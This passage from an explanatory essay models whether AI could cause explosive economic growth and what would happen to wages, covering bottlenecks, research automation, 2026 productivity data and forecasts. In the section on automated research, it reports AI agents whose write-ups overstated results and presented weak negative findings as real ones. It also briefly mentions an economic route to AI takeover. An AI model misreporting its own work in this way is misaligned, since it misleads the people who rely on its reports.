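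In Hoffman's model, the dispute is about whether better software belongs in S, which each project has to produce for itself, or in H, which anyone can buy. If projects share or license their algorithms, a newcomer can assemble a state-of-the-art AI whenever that is profitable. A project that falls behind can pay to catch up, and every AI's progress depends on that of the wider economy. Many projects would probably grow together, though whether people could keep control among so many winners is a separate question. If projects keep their algorithms secret, the leader keeps its advantage.

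Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single agent that controls everything of importance. Hoffman observes that rapid self-improvement would produce a singleton only if it were the fastest route available, because an AI that improved itself quickly in isolation would lose to one that improved faster by trading.

Yudkowsky's outcome requires increasing returns as well as secrecy. Suppose two secretive projects have the same a and b, but one has a head start. If a + b is below 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's shrinks towards 1. If the sum is exactly 1, a leader that starts out twice as capable stays twice as capable. The leader pulls away only if returns are increasing, meaning the sum is above 1. Hanson could therefore be right about many winners even if projects guard their algorithms closely.

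### Do early leads last?

Sytsma (2026) studied this question for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, using a model of two rival countries or blocs. The model tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in AI quality, AI adoption, and hardware. It assumes that AI can do any human job and that both sides can deploy it reliably.

When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, two equations decide whether a lead lasts:

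change in quality gap = m·(quality gap) + β·(deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = ρ·(quality gap) + n·(deployment gap)

The numbers m and n are negative if the follower catches up by copying. The number β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. If m and n are both negative, the lead fades when m·n is greater than β·ρ and grows when m·n is smaller.

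For example, suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, so m·n = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and both gaps end up growing by 10% a year, because the leader learns from use faster than the follower can copy what leaks.

Hardware shortages can slow the leader but also protect its lead. A richer leader can spend more on chips and data centres, use AI more widely, learn more from that use and become richer still. This loop doesn't require AI that does AI research. It combines the reinvestment at the centre of the economic route with learning from experience.

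Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The leader started with an advantage lasting between three months and two years, and each simulation covered 20 years. In about 21% of runs, the two sides were on course to converge. In another 28%, the lead was growing slowly, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher at the end. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

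Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning a positive m. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and the loop between learning and deployment drove the remaining two.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for m. Sytsma drew m evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-reinforcing progress by assumption. Of the remaining 1,500 or so runs, more than half converged, and the leader got a hundredfold advantage in 82, or about 5%. In this model, reinvestment alone can make a lead permanent, but it rarely produces an overwhelming one within 20 years.

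Leads that come from reinvestment are also easier to stop. Sytsma tested a package of measures, such as controls on advanced chips and restrictions on supply chains, that the follower adopts once the leader is five times richer. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but only 6% of cases with it.

The model is about countries, and AI companies could behave differently. Employees change jobs and suppliers sell to everyone, so knowledge probably leaks faster between two companies in the same city than between rival blocs. Faster leaks would favour many winners, unless AI did so much of the research that few employees were left to hire away.

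### What automated research adds

Replication and research reinforce each other. More machines produce more output, which pays for more research, and research makes the next machines better. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises a 2026 working paper that combines these effects in one growth model. In the model, AI workers help produce goods, improve technology in general, design better chips and write better AI software. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

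Whether it does depends on labour's share of income today, how quickly returns to research diminish in each field, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI can do. Using published estimates of the first two, Davidson and colleagues find that AI would need to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector. Doing 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

A simplified calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the threshold is so low. Let f be the share of tasks in every sector that AI can do. AI labour depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software. If AI labour grows 1% faster, the total labour available to each sector grows f% faster, and this feeds back into AI labour through four links.

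| Link | Extra growth of AI labour |
|---|---|
| More output pays for more chips | 1.0 × f% |
| Better general technology raises output further | 0.3 × f% |
| Chip research improves chips | 5.0 × f% |
| Software research improves AI software | 0.8 × f% |
| Total | 7.1 × f% |

If the total is more than 1%, each round of growth sets off a bigger one. That happens once f passes 1/7.1, or about 14%. At half that level, each round is half as big as the one before, so growth doubles (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2). Most of the acceleration therefore comes close to the threshold, so AI could have a modest early effect on growth and a large one soon afterwards.

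The table shows that rapid growth does not require automated research. Without research on general technology, chips or software, only the first link remains, and the total reaches 1% only when machines can do every task, which is the self-replicating economy of the AK model. But automated research could bring rapid growth forward to a time when people still do more than four-fifths of the work.

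Links between sectors matter more than any one sector. If AI did all software research and nothing else, the total in this example would be 0.8%, and progress would speed up without exploding. If AI could also do a little over 3% of the tasks everywhere else, growth would cross the threshold. In a similar example from Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and a small amount of automation elsewhere lead to an explosion within six years.

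Chip research has a large effect because returns to it have historically diminished slowly. In the column by Davidson and colleagues, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods. The factor is five in the underlying working paper and in the table. Both estimates depend on chips continuing to improve as fast as they have for decades. If chips became harder to improve, the threshold would be higher.

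The 13% figure has two other weaknesses. An economy just past the threshold could go many decades without dramatic change. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. However, Davidson and colleagues show that growth could explode even with bottlenecks if AI learned to do new tasks quickly enough.

The futurist Naam is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). Naam calculates from current data that the loop in which AI builds better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop's current strength corresponds to a total of 0.1% to 0.2% in the table, it would make progress 11% to 25% faster and then level off. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Naam asks whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion by building its own successors, while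 most of the feedback in the table comes from better chips and from an economy that can afford more of them.

### Can AI do the research yet?

AI agents are already good at research problems where a score measures progress. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agents beat the human record over about 10,000 runs. They were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they had few new ideas and needed people's latest records to keep improving.

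Most research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments and full web access.

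The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to the human authors' but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

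These were mostly failures of judgement, and more money would not have fixed them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that depends less on reviewers' opinions. Agents were asked to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups made the results sound better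 than they were, which is a problem for any company that plans to rely on AI agents' reports of their own research. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but they already knew about it, so their results are little evidence of whether agents can invent such a method.

Choosing a good question may be harder still for AI. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that picked its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and scored them low on novelty and generality.

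AI companies' own figures show much faster change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that, for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By type of work, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

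None of these percentages is f in the growth model. An agent that completes 46% of short tasks is not doing 46% of the research, because people still choose the tasks, check the results and do the work that agents cannot. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is as useful as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about two-thirds more productive. That is a large gain, but the estimate is rough and rests on the opinions of people who use the tools every day.

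People still seem to supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study. One specialist in the first stage of training said that an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought that people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last. Anthropic has described a more advanced stage, with people making less than 10% of decisions about research direction, The Decoder reported in June 2026. The company also said that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

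Faster research should eventually make models improve faster, but so far the difference is small. According to the same Russian report, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day for each OpenAI researcher, up from 0.5. Yet on OpenAI's version of an Epoch AI capabilities index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year, which covers a different period, starting in late 2024. Some of the agents' work may not have reached finished models yet, and some may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

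OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined projects under human direction. It wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up more of its researchers' time, and that computing power could become a tighter limit as other limits ease. In Hoffman's model, a tighter limit on computing power means a larger b. An AI project in that position would need to put more of its effort into trade or find investors willing to buy the chips.

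## What could keep growth slow, and what do the figures show so far?

The estimate that AI could set off explosive growth by doing 13% of tasks assumes that no task is a bottleneck. Economists who expect slower growth think bottlenecks will matter most.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and every unit of output takes one unit of each of ten tasks. Each worker can do one unit of any one task a day, so with ten workers on each task, the economy produces ten units a day. Then machines become able to do as much of nine of the tasks as needed, without workers. If the 90 displaced workers cannot do the tenth task, output stays at ten units a day. If they can all learn it, output rises to 100. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at the tenth task, however much the machines improve at the other nine.

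A tenfold gain spread over fifty years is still growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the usual rate in rich countries. So a bottleneck can allow a long boom, but not growth that keeps accelerating.

### Weak links

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly tend to grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, tasks are gross complements, and machines gradually take over more of them. Each newly automated task raises capital's share of income. But as machines multiply, the tasks they already do become so cheap that buyers spend a smaller part of their income on them, which lowers capital's share.

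Suppose firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. If nothing else improves, the model's output per person ends up growing at the rate

θ / (1 − σ).

With θ at 1% and σ at 0.5, growth is 2% a year, and it is still about 2% after 300 years, when machines do 95% of the tasks. In the example that Aghion and colleagues simulate, capital's share of income settles at about a third. People earn the other two-thirds even though their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero, because the tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

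In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) compared this idea with American history. They had ChatGPT's research tool list essential tasks and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth did not speed up. This is the best historical evidence for what Jones and Tonetti call weak links, which are tasks that hold back everything else.

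Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. This figure relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation happened, which are weak evidence, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as those estimates, the minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points a year.

They also calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of GDP. Output rises by a factor of

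(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, so at that value infinitely productive programming would raise output by less than 1%. They take a third of GDP as a rough figure for all cognitive work, and infinite productivity there would raise output by less than 20%.

Those gains are too low as a forecast because displaced workers stay idle in the formula. If they moved into the remaining jobs and were just as productive there, automating all thinking work would raise output by about 48%. The gain also depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.75, output more than triples even if nobody changes jobs.

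Jones and Tonetti simulate the longer run in an economy where automation also speeds up research, and research makes more automation possible. "Explosion" in the table means that income becomes infinite in the model.

| The last human tasks | Machines improve as they have in American business | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | 2.5% growth in 2075, explosion after 2100 | About 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040, explosion before 2060 |
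| Their share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | 2.5% growth in 2075, 19% in the very long run | Also an explosion before 2060 |
| People always do 3% of tasks | 2.5% growth in 2075, 0.5% in the very long run | Fast growth for a time, then 0.5% |

In the left-hand column, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend, and the three rows are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

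How fast machines take over the remaining human tasks largely determines which column applies. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate measure of the strength of the feedback between automation and research:

(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%.

Growth eventually explodes if the feedback is above 1, unless some tasks are never automated. The 0.5% is the rate at which people improve at their own tasks, which Jones and Tonetti chose by judgement. American business automates 1.7% of its remaining tasks a year, which puts the feedback almost exactly at 1. The computer industry automates 4%, which puts it at about 2. Past automation was already close to the threshold of 1, and an economy that close takes generations to accelerate.

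In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critic of the paper expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones has himself modelled faster automation, as a co-author of the Anthropic working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In one of its scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. The working paper gives no probability for that scenario.

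### Would a bottleneck last?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) accepts that essential tasks can limit output but argues that machines eventually do all of them. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. For output to grow without limit, bottleneck work must keep expanding or become endlessly more valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and moving goods. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding up growth or becoming endlessly expensive. Restrepo suggests that it includes arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists.

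The argument assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. In the ten-task economy, suppose that a machine could do the tenth task, but only with a thousand times as much computing power as any of the others. At first nobody would use it. As the other nine tasks got cheaper, almost all spending would go to the tenth, and its price would rise until using the machine became profitable. Firms would then automate the task, and output could grow again.

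Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output is approximately

Y = A · (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace what people do, and A converts computing into output. (Supplementary work adds a further amount that does not grow.) H is fixed for a given population, so output eventually grows at the same rate as Q.

H is very large at present. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. By these estimates, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all the computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would take 16 to 23 years to catch up. The comparison is crude, since a machine may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

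Restrepo's result also takes the growth of computing power, Q, as given. If Q grows by 5% a year, so does output, but the model leaves out the building of the power stations and chip plants behind that growth. Even when AI does all the science, technology improves only as fast as the growth of computing power allows, without the explosion that Jones and Tonetti find.

### What the two sides disagree about

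The two models are more compatible than they appear from their conclusions. Restrepo's first premise is that machines eventually do everything, which is also the case in the top row of Jones and Tonetti's table. The remaining dispute is over whether there is some essential task that machines can't do, and for how long.

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably do several tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Restrepo replies that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. Few parents would keep a sick child from a much better doctor just because it was a machine. His argument works when people care about results, but it is weaker when they specifically want a human or the law requires one.

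But some of these tasks are probably not bottlenecks. For example, an economy can double its steel output without playing more football matches. Jones and Tonetti's formula treats every task as essential, so in their model professional sport could limit the growth of the whole economy.

The economic route to AI takeover has even fewer bottlenecks. Trammell and Korinek showed that the stock of machines can grow explosively while consumption still depends on human workers. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would slow GDP growth but wouldn't stop mines, chip plants and robot factories from supplying one another, though a shortage of electricians might. Baumol's effect also makes a machine economy look smaller than it is, because falling prices can keep its share of GDP near a third while its output multiplies. Slow GDP growth is therefore better evidence about living standards than about who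 controls physical resources.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links could bring on the dangers of AI sooner even while they delay the benefits. An AI that is superhuman only at software would add little to output, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

### Energy, chips, politics and habit

Even if machines can do a task, firms need electricity, equipment, permission and a reason to change how they work.

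The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity last year, nearly 2% of the world's total, and could use 950 by 2030, according to the Hungarian report *Valóban szárnyal az amerikai gazdaság, vagy csak az AI-beruházások hajtják a növekedést?* (Világgazdaság, 2026). That would be growth of about 14% a year. Computing power can grow faster, because newer chips do more with the same electricity, but power stations and grids take years to build.

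Chips are scarce too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that memory chip prices have risen sharply, and they expect demand to exceed production capacity for some time. High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, so a shortage of this kind should last about as long as it takes to build new plants. Denain and Rivière estimated that ordinary factories take two years or more to build in most Western countries, and chip plants are harder to build.

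Local opposition could delay construction further. Economists and investors expect the Democrats' victories in the November 2026 midterm elections to make American data centres slower and more expensive to build, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Some opponents want a moratorium, while others want less. In a World Economic Forum survey, 79% of chief economists expected significant resistance from local communities, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026).

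Most firms have also changed little about how they work. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data reported in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains. Competition could speed up adoption.

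Finally, a lack of data could keep growth slow, because AI systems learn many jobs from records of people doing them. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which work produces these records as a by-product. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls according to a power law. For instance, it might halve between year 10 and year 20, halve again by year 40, and again by year 80. Industries with plenty of data can automate quickly while the rest of the economy lags behind, especially if little of their data is useful elsewhere.

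Once owners can reinvest and capital grows, growth in the model still explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data soon becomes much less useful. The data that machines have learned from doesn't wear out, and it improves their work on old tasks and lets them take on new ones.

### Investment and productivity by late 2026

American spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, according to Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened if this spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, so the boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the extra household spending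 caused by higher share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%.

This estimate measures the construction boom's effect on demand and leaves out whatever the finished data centres contribute to production. Imported equipment counts towards the GDP of the countries that make it, so the boom has added more to world output than the American figure suggests.

Private investment outside AI has weakened in the United States. Furman finds that it fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres. Spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell by 22% in a year. A self-replicating industrial economy would need many new factories, but firms in the United States are building fewer.

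The productivity figures are harder to interpret. Output per hour at American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, as The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports. But Carollo and colleagues find that most of the improvement came before generative AI could have caused it.

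Firms can also raise output per hour for a time by working their staff and equipment harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it) that removes this effect. This measure rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Imas is more optimistic in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and sees signs of AI's effect in the revised national figures available by March 2026. Furman also thinks productivity gains from AI are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

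### How far apart are the forecasts?

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for automating all work is 2040.

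Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about how far AI can improve itself with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects better AI to use those resources so much more efficiently that problems such as slow learning soon disappear. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to put a high probability on that.

Two other forecasts from November 2026 are closer to Kokotajlo's than to Erdil's. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but agrees with sceptics that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

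In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they still consider economic growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable expectation. They cite higher figures from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10% to 15%, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has suggested 30% or more.

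### What would tell the models apart?

Today's overall growth rate is almost no help in predicting whether growth will explode. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulations look the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything, and in the model by Davidson and colleagues, most of the acceleration happens near the threshold. Growth of around 2% is evidence only against models in which the explosion should already have started. Spending on data centres is not much more useful, because it reflects what investors hope to earn, and they could be wrong.

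The share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year would be much more informative. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates slowly for generations if this rate stays near 1.7%, but explodes before 2060 if the rate is 4%. The extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues' paper needs a rate of roughly 8%. That estimate assumes that cognitive jobs are about 62% of employment, the 2025 figure in Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030*. Adoption surveys do not measure the automation rate, because they count firms that use AI rather than tasks that people no longer do.

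Prices could test Restrepo's argument. The weak-links argument and Restrepo's theory both imply that the remaining human tasks will become more expensive. If the price of rewiring a building kept rising for many years and no firm found a machine to do it, the case for lasting bottlenecks would be stronger. Restrepo would look right if machines took over soon after the price rose above the cost of using them.

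For the economic route, the output of machine-making industries matters most. In Binder's model of the first years after full automation, the output of electricity and other utilities doubles in 4.3 years, or grows about 17% a year. The projected growth of data centres to 2030 adds only about 0.4% a year to the world's electricity use. A machine economy expanding on Binder's schedule would be obvious in these figures, even if GDP still looked ordinary.

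Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, The Tribune reports. Full automation would push the share towards zero, whereas in the middle row of Jones and Tonetti's table it stays at almost two-thirds of income by their measure. But the share was already falling long before generative AI, so a new low is weak evidence about which model is right. A fall of several points within a few years would be harder to explain without AI.

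There is a public bet on whether American GDP per person will rise by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives the odds as four to one against. The rise counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough to win. Even in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth is far lower, at about 6% in 2030. Missing the 15% mark would not disprove Restrepo's theory, because the theory gives no date.

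## What happens to human wages when workers can be copied?

Workers benefit when they do essential tasks that machines can't. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, people keep about two-thirds of all income because nobody can manufacture more workers for those tasks. Once machines can do the last of them, an employer who needs another worker can buy a machine instead, so the scarcity of workers no longer supports wages.

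### Why wages rise before they fall

Trammell and Korinek explain partial automation with a model in which output needs many equally important tasks. Machines do some of these tasks exactly as well as people and cannot do the others at all. If machines can do a fraction b of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, then K machines and L workers produce an output Y given by

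1/Y = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L.

The table applies the formula to one worker and 99 machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 80% | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| 90% | 55 | 30 | 55% |
| 95% | 86 | 19 | 22% |
| 99% or more | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Automation raises the worker's wage at first because she can concentrate on the shrinking list of tasks that the output of all 99 machines depends on. Her wage peaks when machines can do about 90% of the tasks. Beyond that point, so little work needs a person that each additional person adds less and less. When machines can do 99% of the tasks, output is at its highest, but she is one unit of labour among a hundred and earns what a machine earns, which returns her wage to its starting level.

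Trammell and Korinek summarise work by Korinek and Suh, who fitted a similar model to economic data and also found that wages rise, then fall, then stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise robust. They are less sure how far wages would fall, because versions of the model that predict very different wages after full automation all fit today's data.

In Hanson's version, the change takes only a few years. He ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers, and computers take over from the bottom of the ranking. In his example, people's advantage three-quarters of the way up the ranking is three times their advantage a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in about four years. By the model's formulas, output per person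 more than doubles over that time while wages fall by about a quarter. Wages could keep rising only if people's advantage in the last remaining jobs were practically unlimited.

### What does it cost to replace a worker?

In Hanson's basic model, wages rise in line with output per person until machine workers become worth building. Investors then build them until a machine worker earns just enough to cover the cost of owning it. A person who does the same work can charge no more than that, so

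wage = P × (r + p),

where P is the price of a machine worker, r is the interest rate and p is the rate at which the price is falling. The owner has to earn interest on the money tied up in the machine, and also has to make up for the value it loses as cheaper ones come out. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, the interest rate is 15% and prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. Owning the machine then costs about $50,000 a year.

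If r and p stay the same, the wage falls as fast as the price. The price halves five times in ten years, so a replacement cost of $50,000 a year falls to about $1,560, or 78 cents an hour for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. Cheaper goods would not make up the difference, because Hanson measures the price of computers relative to goods in general.

Wages could therefore fall below what a person needs to live on. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that a human population grows until wages barely cover subsistence. Hanson applies the same reasoning to machines, whose numbers can grow as fast as investors will pay for them. Wages settle at the subsistence cost of a machine, which needs no food or housing. Hanson expects people to work fewer hours once their pay is negligible, and they would then need other income, such as a return on capital.

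His model also leaves out the cost of electricity, which matters more as hardware gets cheaper. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a machine that draws one kilowatt uses 10 cents of electricity an hour. In the example, the hardware cost falls to 10 cents an hour after about sixteen years. Wages would then fall more slowly, unless the machines also came to use less power.

Restrepo agrees that the cost of replacement sets the wage but finds that the cost does not keep falling. Once computers do all the bottleneck work, a worker's pay converges to

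wage = A × C,

where C is the computing power it would take to replace the worker and A is the output that one more unit of computing power adds. Suppose that replacing an electrician takes ten units of computing power, each of which could produce $5,000 of output a year elsewhere. The electrician earns $50,000, because hiring her frees ten units for other work. If she has several skills, what counts is the job that would take the most computing power.

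In Restrepo's model, doubling the economy's computing power eventually doubles output without changing the value of each unit of computing power. The electrician's wage stays at $50,000 while the economy grows, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Better software doesn't necessarily lower her pay either. If every job came to need half as much computing power, replacing her would take five units instead of ten, but each unit would produce twice as much. Her pay falls if the computing power needed to do her job drops faster than the computing power needed for other jobs.

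Some people would keep supplementary work that machines never take over, but their wages would not rise. So many people would want this work that its pay would be too low to make automation worthwhile for firms.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before human-level AI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But the argument compares the final wage with an economy that has no useful computing power, so it holds even for the worker in the table, whose wage rises from 1 before any automation to a peak of 30 and then falls back to 1. It also covers only total wages, so people with some skills can lose while others gain.

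How abruptly workers lose out depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers move to the remaining tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and software is the obstacle, each breakthrough replaces people at once. Workers whose last task is automated this way immediately lose the extra pay they earned because their labor was scarce.

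### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

A common reply is that people will always have something to sell, however good machines become, because of comparative advantage. By this principle, which goes back to Ricardo, two sides can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each specialises in whatever it gives up least to produce.

Suppose that in an hour a person can cook 1 meal or produce 1 engineering drawing, while an AI with a robot body can cook 100 meals or produce 1,000 drawings. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 drawings for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only 1.

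When the number of AIs is fixed, this difference can raise the person's wage a lot. If drawings sell for $5 each, an AI can earn $5,000 an hour by drawing, so anyone who wants it to cook instead has to pay $50 a meal. A person who cooks can charge almost as much and earn nearly $50 an hour, about ten times what they would earn by drawing.

Now suppose that anyone can run another AI for $1 an hour. Then nobody has to take an AI off drawing to get a meal cooked. An AI can cook a hundred meals in that hour, so a person who cooks one meal an hour earns at most a cent. The price of a drawing has fallen to a tenth of a cent, and cooking still pays a person ten times as much as drawing. Comparative advantage is as large as before, but it only determines which job pays best, and whether that job pays enough to live on depends on the price of AI time.

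The argument that comparative advantage will protect human wages depends on AI time being scarce. That fits poorly with the usual assumption that AI is capital that firms can buy and copy. When a firm can start another copy, the cost of putting an AI on a job is the price of that copy, not the value of the other work the AI could have done. If AIs could do every job for a ten-thousandth of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, people could still earn something through trade, but less than a tenth of a cent an hour.

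At such prices people might get no work at all. The textbook example leaves out what a worker costs the employer besides wages. A human cook takes up kitchen space, needs instructions, works more slowly than a machine and makes mistakes that somebody has to catch. If this costs the employer 10 cents an hour and the cook adds only a cent's worth of meals in that hour, the employer would lose money even if she worked for free.

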